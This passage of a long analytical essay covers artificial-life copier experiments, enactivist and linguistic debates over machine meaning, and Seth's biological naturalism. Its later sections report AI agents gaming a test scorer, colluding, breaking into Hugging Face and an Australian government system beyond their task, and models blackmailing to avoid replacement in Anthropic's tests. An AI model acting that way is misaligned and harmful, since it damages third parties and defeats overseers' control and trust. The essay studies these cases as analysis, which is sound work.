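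Copiers did not arise in every language. In a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise in a soup.

Two of the same researchers and three others have since revised the explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that finds a copier as soon as it appears, whether or not it spreads. The detector runs a program against random partners for five generations and checks how much of the program survives. They could then compare the soup with randomly generated programs that had never interacted.

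| Where the programs came from | Programs tested, on average, before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

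The value 64 helps because it is the distance from any byte to the matching place in the partner program. Knierim and colleagues also tried changing about one byte in 200 at a time, since generating whole programs from scratch might seem an unfair shortcut. With the best mixture, this took 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed. When they limited how far programs in the soup could build on pieces that earlier programs had copied, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

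This comparison slightly favors chance over the soup, because the researchers used their knowledge of copiers to choose the last two mixtures. With all byte values equally likely, chance alone took about six times as long as the soup. Even so, interaction no longer looks especially creative. The earlier result was about takeovers, which cannot happen unless programs meet. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search, so it is also unsurprising that chance can find a copier.

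### Is copying the same as living?

*Computational Life* treats the takeover as the start of life. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, an essay adapted from his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas claims more broadly that life is computation. He starts from von Neumann, who designed on paper a machine that reads coded instructions, copies them and builds another machine like itself. In 1994 a computer ran a version of the design, which needs 63 billion steps to reproduce once. Cells work in a similar way. When the next three letters of the genetic code are CGA, the cell adds the amino acid arginine to the protein it is making. He concludes that DNA is literally a program. And since any computer can imitate any other, he thinks that what a program runs on makes no difference in principle.

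The Berggruen Institute's announcement of the first part of the book summarises him as arguing that self-reproduction is inherently computational, and that life therefore is too. The step from reproduction to life is the weak one, since a chain letter is not alive even though people copy it, and a mule is alive but has no offspring. Defenders of the argument could reply that a mule's cells still divide.

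The Financial Times column *Is the essence of life computational?* illustrates his view with a kidney transplant. A patient would not care whether the new kidney was made of living tissue or carbon nanotubes, as long as it worked. That is true, but the nanotube kidney would have to filter real blood, and a perfect simulation of a kidney on a laptop would leave the patient as ill as before. So the example supports the idea that other materials could do the work of living tissue, which Boden accepts, but gives no reason to think software could.

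Copying is also different from autopoiesis. A copier in the soup writes its instructions into another program's string and does nothing to repair its own. It does not make its own boundary either, because the researchers fixed every program's length at 64 bytes. Maturana and Varela thought that the first cells might have been unable to reproduce. Something may have broken a cell in two by accident, and each half could have gone on producing itself. In their theory, self-production comes first and reproduction develops later.

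The soup as a whole comes closer to autopoiesis than any single program in it. Once programs that copy themselves are common, they overwrite damaged neighbours with working copies, so the population keeps restoring its own parts. But the soup doesn't make its own boundary, so it is nearer to the systems Dempster called sympoietic.

### A language-model agent, line by line

Unlike the soup, the machines that people now argue about were designed to be useful. They are agents built on language models. In each agent, a program calls the model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and saves notes for later steps. The definition of autopoiesis applies to such an agent as follows.

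| What the definition requires | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A network of processes makes, changes and destroys the system's components. | It writes, edits and deletes notes and files. It does not make the model's weights, which come from an earlier training run, or the chips. |
| The components keep regenerating that network. | Its notes affect what it does next, but they do not rebuild the weights or the program that calls the model. |
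| The components mark the system off as a separate thing in the space where they exist. | The operating system and the owner's permissions determine where it ends. |
| In a living thing, all this happens in physical space. | Factories, technicians and power stations do the physical work. |

The agent comes closest on the first line and fails most clearly on the third. Maturana and Varela did not count self-sustaining chemical networks in a container as living for a similar reason, because the container's walls set the network's limits. An agent that copied its weights to another server would be no closer, because it did not make the weights and somebody else maintains the server.

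An operator can stop an agent for a year and then restart it, but this difference between agents and organisms matters less than it seems. On Maturana and Varela's account, a living system that stopped producing itself even briefly would have died. Boden is more lenient, because a frozen spore may have stopped metabolising altogether, yet nobody calls it dead if it can start again. On her account, the agent is not alive because it has no metabolism to suspend.

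The word "autonomous" makes agents sound more alive than they are. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) point out that roboticists often use it for a machine that can do a task unaided, while researchers in artificial life commonly use it for systems that organise themselves. Agents have become much more autonomous in the roboticists' sense, but an agent that works unaided for a day does no more to maintain its own body than one that works for a minute.

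The enactivists' claim that present machines are not alive holds up, at least on their own definition of life. A machine that ran its own power stations and chip factories, like the ones Roden imagines, would be a harder case because it would make its own components. Enactivists would then have to decide whether a fence around the site could count as a membrane.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

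Their other premise, that only living things make sense of a world, is harder to defend. The best-known argument that language models mean nothing does not mention life. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. They represent it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding is working out *i* from *e*. A system trained on text alone receives expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two go together, however much text it has.

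They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus does not know what rope or coconuts are, but it remembers how B used to respond to similar messages and replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, an early language model, produced "You're not going to get away with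 this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The story was wrong as a prediction about behaviour, since a current chatbot gives usable advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, but a language model has read descriptions of bears, ropes and catapults by people with experience of them. Bender and Koller can fairly reply that they limited their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text, while developers now also train models on pictures, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether the code they write works. But the argument then no longer applies to most of the chatbots people use, which makes it much less useful.

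Good advice does not refute their claim about meaning, which is separate from the prediction. If the octopus had happened to give the right answer and saved A's life, it still would not have known what a bear was.

### Words that get their meaning from other words

Hayles thinks this approach starts from the wrong idea of meaning. She told The Good Robot that words get meaning from other words as well as from things, and that most of the meanings people construct come from relations between words, as with "democracy", which nobody can point at. A language model learns that "king" is to "queen" roughly as "man" is to "woman", and it draws analogies and then inferences from billions of such relations. She concludes that language models do create meaning, although their lack of a body limits it.

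Democracy is a poor counterexample to Bender and Koller, because they allow communicative intents to be about abstract things such as bank accounts. A better test is whether relations between words are enough to give the words meaning. Bender and Koller mention the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. A reader of the dictionary might notice that one character relates to a second as a third does to a fourth, and still not know whether the characters referred to royalty or kitchenware.

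Hayles can answer that the text does connect with the world, through the people who wrote it. She says language models have learned a great deal about the world this way. People also learn by testimony, and someone who has never been to Antarctica can know a lot about it from books. But that reader has probably felt cold and seen ice, and a model trained only on text has no such experience to draw on. Her position is therefore most plausible for subjects that people know mainly through words, such as law or literary history.

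She also says that anyone who uses ChatGPT can see that its answers have meaning. This will not persuade Bender and Koller, because in their story a woman finds meaning in every message the octopus sends.

Hayles illustrates the limits of a mind without a body by saying that AI cannot work out the height of a small stack of coins, which a kindergarten child could do with a ruler. She doesn't name a model that failed, so the example needs testing on current models before anyone uses it. It is a weak example in any case, because finding the height doesn't require a body. The United States Mint publishes the thickness of its coins, so three pennies, a dime and a nickel come to 3 × 1.52 + 1.35 + 1.95 = 7.86 millimetres. A fairer test would use objects that nobody has measured or described.

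### What text leaves out

Psychologists have measured how much a model can learn about the physical world from words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared language models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Participants had rated, for instance, how pleasant the thing a word names is, how strongly they experience it through smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet with it.

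The models agreed with people most on qualities that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on sensory qualities, and least on those that involve moving the body. Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on qualities related to vision.

This result supports Hayles's position, including the limits she puts on it. Text seems to carry a good deal of what people know, but less about smelling a flower or kicking a ball. The effect of images is less certain, because the models with visual training also differed from the others in other ways. A model could also match people's ratings without understanding the words, by learning which ratings people tend to give.

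The study supports enactivists less than it appears to. They would expect a system without a body to miss something, and it did. But adding pictures seems to have closed part of the gap, and a system can take in pictures without being alive. If robots with touch sensors and moving limbs closed the rest, that would show that the system had lacked sensors and movement rather than a metabolism.

Enactivists can reply that this concerns only reference, which is one kind of meaning. A camera may help a machine connect the word "rope" to ropes. But a rope also matters to somebody who is drowning, while a robot could identify every rope in a harbour without any of them mattering to it.

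### Meaning between a person and a model

Some enactivists have begun to reconsider language models, among them Tom Froese, who helped sort out the senses of "autonomy" in 2007. One approach is to look for meaning in the conversation instead of inside the machine. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which draws on enactivism, grants that a model has no intentionality of its own, in that its states are not about anything for the model itself, but holds that it still takes part in making meaning because the user and the model keep influencing each other. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) explains the underlying idea, "participatory sense-making". When an interaction begins to sustain itself, the people in it together create meaning that neither brought to it.

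Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a letter of condolence. She rejects its draft as too smooth, and in doing so realises that she wants to mention an old quarrel. The exchange helped shape the letter she sends, so she did more than use the chatbot to type up a thought she already had.

However, only the user has lost a friend. A diary can also show its owner what she thinks, but we don't say that it takes part in her grieving. The chatbot is more active than a diary because it responds to what the user writes. *Geospatial semantics* (2009) reports that the enactivist Hanne De Jaegher extended sense-making to interactions between agents, but whether a chatbot is an agent in this sense is the point in dispute. The newer accounts describe the conversation better than the tool view does, but they give no new reason to accept or reject the premise that only living things make sense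 of a world.

That premise needs more support than enactivists usually give it. They explain well how living things come to have something at stake, but this doesn't show that there is no other way to have it. Suppose a robot had to find its own electricity and replace its worn parts from scrap, and would stop for good if it failed. It would not be autopoietic in the strict sense, because it doesn't build itself from molecules, but it would be precarious and would act to avoid its own breakdown. Enactivists who base sense-making on self-production would say that nothing matters to this robot, while those who base it on precariousness would find it hard to agree.

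At the other extreme, Agüera y Arcas holds that intelligence is prediction, whatever does the predicting, and that language models are therefore truly intelligent, according to Poggio Lab's introduction to an interview with him. He may be right about intelligence, but the point of the octopus story is that the octopus predicts very well without knowing what a coconut is. A theory of intelligence as prediction must also explain what the predictions are about.

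### Does feeling need a living body?

Asking whether anything matters to a machine raises the question of whether it could feel anything. Hayles separates the two questions because cognition, as she defines it, does not need consciousness. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the British neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may well need life, a position he calls biological naturalism.

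Seth first separates consciousness from intelligence. People associate the two because they find both in themselves, and a machine that uses language seems especially likely to have an inner life. He then questions whether a brain is a computer. Someone can copy a program from one computer to another because the program is separate from the machine. In a brain, activity changes the cells, and the cells' chemistry changes the activity, so there may be no program to copy.

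Seth's positive argument starts from the theory that brains work by prediction. A brain predicts what is outside the body, but it also has to predict and regulate what is inside, such as heart rate and blood chemistry, because the animal dies if these go too far wrong. He thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from within, and that all other experience builds on it. The need extends to single cells, which have to keep producing themselves. A language model also predicts, but its existence does not depend on its predictions in this way.

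He does not claim to have proved this. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, but each also evolved and is made largely of carbon compounds, so it is hard to tell from these examples which of these features matters.

The classic reply comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she insists throughout that she feels the same. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that her experience would fade while she remained rational and noticed nothing. If it would not fade, experience does not require living cells.

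Seth doubts that such parts are possible. A neuron does more than pass on signals, and its metabolism affects when it fires, so a perfect substitute might have to be something like a living cell. This is a reasonable doubt about the surgery, but it depends on how much of the cell's chemistry affects the mind, which nobody knows yet.

Seth also argues that simulating a process does not always reproduce it, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Defenders of machine consciousness answer that simulating some processes does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really does add. These comparisons don't settle whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like addition. Anyone who already thinks that feeling is a way of regulating a body will conclude that simulating consciousness does not produce it.

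### Results that would change minds

The dispute about life is partly about what the word means, but some results would still matter to it. If engineers used unfamiliar materials to make a system that produced its own parts and boundary, Boden and the enactivists would have to call it alive, and the enactivists would also have to ask what mattered to it. The claim that life is computation needs a different test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues hope that self-copying programs are only the beginning, and they ask how much complexity soups of programs can produce. If far larger soups produced only slightly better copiers, copying would look like a small part of what makes life remarkable.

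Researchers could test claims about meaning with a laboratory version of Bender and Koller's coconut catapult problem. They would train one model on text alone and others on text with images or text with a robot's movements, then ask each to solve practical problems involving objects that no text describes. If the text-only model did as well as the rest, this would count against Bender and Koller's prediction that such a system eventually reveals its lack of understanding. If it failed and the model trained with a robot's movements succeeded, Hayles would have to set stricter limits on what a model can learn from text alone, and enactivists would have to explain why a body that was not alive had been enough.

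A further experiment could test the enactivists' view more directly. Engineers could build pairs of robots with the same sensors and computing power, and make only one robot in each pair depend on its own success for power and repairs. If the precarious robots coped better with situations their builders had not foreseen, that would be evidence that having something to lose affects how a system understands its surroundings. If they did no better, enactivists could still say that things matter only to the precarious robots, but they could no longer point to any difference in what the robots do.

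Seth's position is the hardest to test. If silicon parts one day replaced the neurons that consciousness depends on, and copied them well enough, patients would report no change whether or not they still felt anything. Many people would still take those reports as strong evidence against him. Experiments on living brains could tell us more. Seth's case would be much stronger if experience varied with the metabolism of the cells even when their signals stayed the same, and Chalmers's case would be much stronger if experience followed the signals alone.

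## Whether a machine must be alive to be dangerous

Asbestos has killed many people without being alive, so danger does not require life. The dispute is about the narrower danger of a machine that keeps working towards something when people try to stop it. Some writers think the serious threat would come from a machine with the self-maintaining agency of an organism. Others think a goal is enough to make a machine dangerous in this way, and a July 2026 test at OpenAI gave them a large real case to cite.

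### Bacteria, viruses and zebra mussels

In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (*Organisms*, 2025), Hossaini argues that machines with organism-like agency are a nearer threat than highly intelligent machines. He points out that intelligence does not motivate anything by itself. He defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, which so far only living things are known to have. Present AI systems pursue goals that people assign them, whereas an organism works first to sustain itself. It takes in energy, makes the compounds its metabolism needs and reproduces.

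Evolution produced this sort of agency long before it produced much intelligence. Hossaini cites research on bees, which can solve number problems by how they fly past a target, and on a slime mould that solved a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. He also describes a crude robot from 1998 that used a very simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If a machine like that could make its own replacements, he writes, it could do widespread harm without intelligence, as smallpox and zebra mussels do. He therefore proposes that engineers limit machines' ability to draw energy directly from their surroundings, and that the energy use of digital systems be audited for signs of unnoticed agents.

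Smallpox is an awkward example for Hossaini because it is a virus. Earlier in the article he contrasts viruses with living things: a bacterium processes energy, but a virus outside a cell is inert. By that test smallpox had no agency, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people by using the metabolism of its hosts. Hossaini is right that a stupid machine could be very dangerous if it could feed and copy itself. But his example suggests that something can do as much harm using energy supplied from outside, which is how every computer program runs.

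### A stake in surviving and a reason to keep running

An organism is precarious, so it always has a reason to act. A mouse, for example, must keep finding food for as long as it lives. A program's reason to keep running can be much more limited. If its task is to copy some files, that reason lasts only until it has copied them.

The program would also give up things that the mouse would not. If crashing itself would get the files copied sooner, it would have a reason to crash. Some animals do die for others, such as worker bees that sting to defend the hive, but biologists explain this by the survival of the bees' relatives.

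People who think a machine needs only a goal to be dangerous can accept all of this. Instrumental convergence applies to the program only while its task lasts, but that may be long enough for it to hurt someone.

In *Living Together*, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence (2017) also denies that the danger depends on an inner life, concluding that people should fear non-sentient intelligence rather than sentient intelligence. He compares minds by an "embodiment factor", which is computing power divided by the rate of communication. Very roughly, he puts the brain at 10¹⁸ operations a second and human communication at 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. A desktop computer performs about 10¹⁰ operations a second and can send 10⁹ bits a second, so its factor is 10. Machines can therefore share far more of their processing than people can. Lawrence adds that something able to share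 all its thoughts would arguably no longer be distinct from whatever it shared them with. He was mainly worried about systems that influence people without their noticing, but his comparison also matters for groups of agents.

### Tests that left no harmless way out

In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, according to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send emails and read sensitive information. In some scenarios the model then faced replacement by a newer version, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases, when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent.

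The scenarios in which the company changed direction are more useful here, because a model that only disagrees with its company about a goal has no survival at stake. A model that resists replacement, by contrast, might be protecting itself or repeating what machines do in stories. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models "consistently chose harm over failure", but also that they preferred ethical means when they had any. The researchers had deliberately removed those means, and Anthropic knew of no case of such behavior outside a test at the time.

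### The break-in at Hugging Face

A little over a year later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the test developers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the specified way.

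OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Of the 100, 66 also sought infrastructure or login details that might be useful more generally. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could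 have passed days earlier by handing in the flags.

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity. By the end of that day, the agents also had administrator access to some of OpenAI's research computers.

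Nobody found signs of hostility. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents knew they had gone beyond their task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered reporting what was happening to people outside the group, but none that did.

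The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The same model had produced about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's output was misleading. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what determines its next step.

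### Agents that ended their own runs

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn about the scorer. One had a large budget of computing time left and hesitated to end its run, but it already expected the scorer to disqualify it and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR does not know how that experiment turned out, but it found other agents that crashed or ended their own runs this way. Another agent abandoned its experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its own task. Others tried to make their own machines reset, although this could erase their recent memory. One of them announced its attempt and sent no further messages.

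The agents used up their runs as they used up computing time, when they expected the result to be worth it. An animal does not treat its life this way. Some agents also passed on their notes as their runs were ending, which fits Bostrom's view that software has more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve any particular copy of itself.

Someone who prefers the comparison with organisms could answer that the group was the organism and the agents were its cells, since cells often die for the sake of a body. Lawrence's remark about minds that share everything gives this some appeal. But the group resembled a virus more than a bacterium, because it could do a great deal, but only inside other people's machines, and it did nothing to supply its own power or build its own hardware. It was also badly integrated, since agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. When many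 runs stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, the group's activity dropped.

Hossaini's energy audits would probably have missed these agents, because OpenAI had started the runs itself and expected them to use a lot of power. His suggestion to look for unusual flows of information would have worked better, because the agents' traffic had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July, before the attack.

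A goal seems to be enough for a machine to start causing harm, but the ability to maintain itself, as an organism does, could determine how long the harm lasts. OpenAI could end the danger by stopping the runs, whereas a machine that found its own energy and made its own parts could carry on after everyone had stopped supplying it.

### Two readings of the case

Supporters of the takeover argument can point out that the agents did serious harm without being alive, hating anyone or wanting to rule. They had the mundane goal of passing a test, and they sought access and login details because these might help. One of METR's investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

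The case is good evidence for the argument's claims that agents with an ordinary goal will look for resources and that developers may not get the goal they intended. It is weaker evidence that people will be unable to stop such agents, because people did stop these agents, although OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack. The agents also planned less well than the argument assumes. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and it did not raise their scores.

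A posthumanist would start with the whole arrangement, which went wrong in many places at once. Hayles would probably call it a cognitive assemblage.

- **The tasks.** None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.
- **The training.** While OpenAI was training a model that contributed to the one behind most of the attack, rewards had reinforced cheating and probing of the surrounding systems.
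- **The safeguards.** OpenAI ran the test without the protections that it gives customers. It later found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied it to this test.
- **The staff.** One team had seen agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed.
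- **Hugging Face.** Its software had flaws that nobody had discovered, and some of its users had left login details exposed online.

OpenAI itself writes of "an ecosystem of misalignment" and reports a result that strongly favours this reading. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to break into the surrounding systems during these tasks. When it added the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. Somebody else should repeat the test, because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its product is safe.

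Even so, a hundredfold fall may protect people less than it seems to, because when agents can communicate, a low rate of misconduct for each agent can still mean a high risk for the group. One agent found the Hugging Face login details and told the others, and within about a day hundreds had joined in.

Later in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour when it ran two cybersecurity challenges 122 times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of these runs (8 per cent), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the attempts failed and did no known harm.

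Since one of these models came from another company, OpenAI's training and management cannot be the whole explanation. But the two test setups had a lot in common. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Out-Law, the institute also had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Missing instructions may partly explain what happened at AISI, but not the OpenAI case, where the agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness.

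### Evidence that would separate them

The two readings are compatible as descriptions of what happened in July 2026. The agents had a reason to try other means because they could not reach their goal by permitted ones, and the arrangement gave them that goal, the opportunity and several days without interruption. The readings differ over what will happen as models improve. Safeguards are obstacles on the takeover argument, and a more capable agent will find more ways round them. On the posthumanist account, safeguards help determine what an agent tries to do, so a good arrangement could keep working.

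| What researchers could try | Result that would favour the takeover argument | Result that would favour the posthumanist account |
|---|---|---|
| Give more capable models solvable tasks, clear limits and full safeguards | Attempts to get round the limits become more common | Attempts stay rare |
| Retrain a model without rewarding it for cheating or probing | The behaviour returns, because it helps with so many goals | The behaviour mostly disappears |
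| Give the same faulty test to models from many companies | The most capable models behave worst, however their makers trained them | Behaviour depends mainly on training, instructions and tools |

Investigators have not yet answered the most useful questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both were outside the scope of METR's own work at OpenAI. OpenAI's finding about the ChatGPT software favours the posthumanist account for present models, but a single result cannot show whether this will last.

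### Projections and tools

Simondon and Ferrando are right that people project an enemy onto machines, and the agents' messages in this incident invite more projection. They mention a "collective", "sacrifice" and "permadeath", but the agents are language models that learned these words from human writing. A reader who finds courage or loyalty in the messages is probably making the mistake Simondon described. The danger remains without the projection, however, because the agents broke into Hugging Face even though, as far as anyone can tell, they had nothing against it.

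The case does more to weaken the view that machines are only tools, at least in Schlienger's version, which treats the machine as a proxy for somebody's intentions. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and nobody there wanted them to attack another company. Some agents even dropped their assigned tasks and took up goals that other agents had suggested.

Bryson could still say, correctly, that OpenAI made a tool badly and used it carelessly. But people normally fix a tool by replacing the faulty part, and OpenAI tried that. In early July it rebuilt the service the agents had used to communicate, which erased all their messages. Less than a day after the next runs began, agents were leaving messages for one another again. The rebuild made little difference because the models had begun doing this during training in May. OpenAI is now also changing the training to reward models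 for recognising a broken task and stopping.

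## Who answers for machines, and which humans posthumanism speaks for

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could retrain its models, but nobody could fine a model or make it pay for the damage. Somebody else has to answer for what a machine does. Critics say posthumanists make it harder to work out who is responsible, because they describe agency as shared by people and machines. Other critics ask which humans posthumanists have in mind when they write about moving beyond the human.

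Jane Bennett, an American political theorist, discussed blame in *Vibrant Matter* (2010) using the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Power lines, trees, software and energy traders all played a part. Bennett thought the grid as a whole had acted, and that people should hesitate before blaming any single party. However, official investigators found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, had let trees grow too close to its lines. The trees were as much a cause of the blackout as the company was, but only the company could have had them cut.

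A posthumanist can therefore reply that saying several things caused a harm does not mean they are equally to blame. People usually blame whoever could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with reasonable effort, and they look for someone able to put it right. Two recent cases show how well this works for machines.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading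 words", but the airline still did not pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument remarkable and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase was Rivers's description of the argument, which would also have excused the airline for mistakes by its human staff.

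Rivers held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found it reasonable for Moffatt to trust one part of the website without checking it against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two slips of addition in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt another 20 dollars.)

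He did this without deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. Another firm, McCarthy Tétrault, reads the decision as reaffirming a well-established principle about organisations' responsibility.

Hayles could call the passenger, the chatbot, the other web page and the staff a cognitive assemblage, and they all contributed to the misunderstanding. Air Canada still bore the whole liability. This was an easy case, though, because the airline had chosen to address its customers through the chatbot, which fits Schlienger's idea of a machine as somebody's proxy well.

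### A break-in that was probably not a crime

In June 2026 OpenAI gave a model in an internal training and evaluation environment the task of finding out how much public money was spent on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* ("OpenAI Admits Mistakes in Its Response to the Break-in at the Australian Health System"), the model had trouble getting the figures and took steps that nobody had authorised. It got into non-public parts of a government system connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, read internal files and login details, and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed any patient's records.

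The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a publicly available address. On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and so wrote to technical counterparts.

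Kwon was admitting to two failures, and the model had no part in one of them, the delay in telling the victim about the break-in. People at OpenAI knew about the break-in and decided to gather more facts first, so theories of shared agency don't change who was at fault for the delay.

Blame for the break-in itself is harder to assign, because nobody at OpenAI asked for it. If the company is to blame, it is for taking poor precautions. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it report a later break-in within 48 hours. That suggests the company could have monitored models this way in June.

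Poor precautions may not amount to a crime. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) ("Australia Is Setting Up an AI Authority"), which draws on Australian reporting, says that OpenAI probably committed no offence under current law. The federal police opened no case because nobody had formally complained. Intent is probably one obstacle to prosecution, since hacking laws are written mainly for people who mean to get in without permission.

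A rapid government review recommended that Australia consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken all reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia has had a similar offence since 2024 for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the directors intended the harm or that a model can have intentions.

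On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, although this one commits it only to considering the offence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that fines would not deter such rich companies and that their executives should face criminal liability. David Shoebridge of the Greens complained that the government considers the toughest measures but never adopts them.

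The proposed offence is compatible with almost any theory of agency, including a posthumanist one. Posthumanists could even help to apply it, because judging which steps were reasonable requires tracing how the model, its task, the monitoring and the staff fitted together. But a court cannot decide who should pay from a description of an assemblage alone, so posthumanists have to bring in a principle of responsibility from elsewhere. In both these cases, that principle is the ordinary idea of reasonable care.

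### What talk of agency can hide

The Swedish anthropologist Alf Hornborg thinks it is a mistake to grant agency to objects. He argues that agency requires purposes, which only living beings have, and that artefacts merely have consequences. He calls the mistake fetishism in Marx's sense, in which relations between people look like powers of things. His best-known example is the steam-powered cotton industry of nineteenth-century Britain. The engines seemed productive because of clever engineering, but the mills also relied on cheap cotton that enslaved people grew on American land. If we credit the engine with the output, we overlook the plantation and the people who profited from it.

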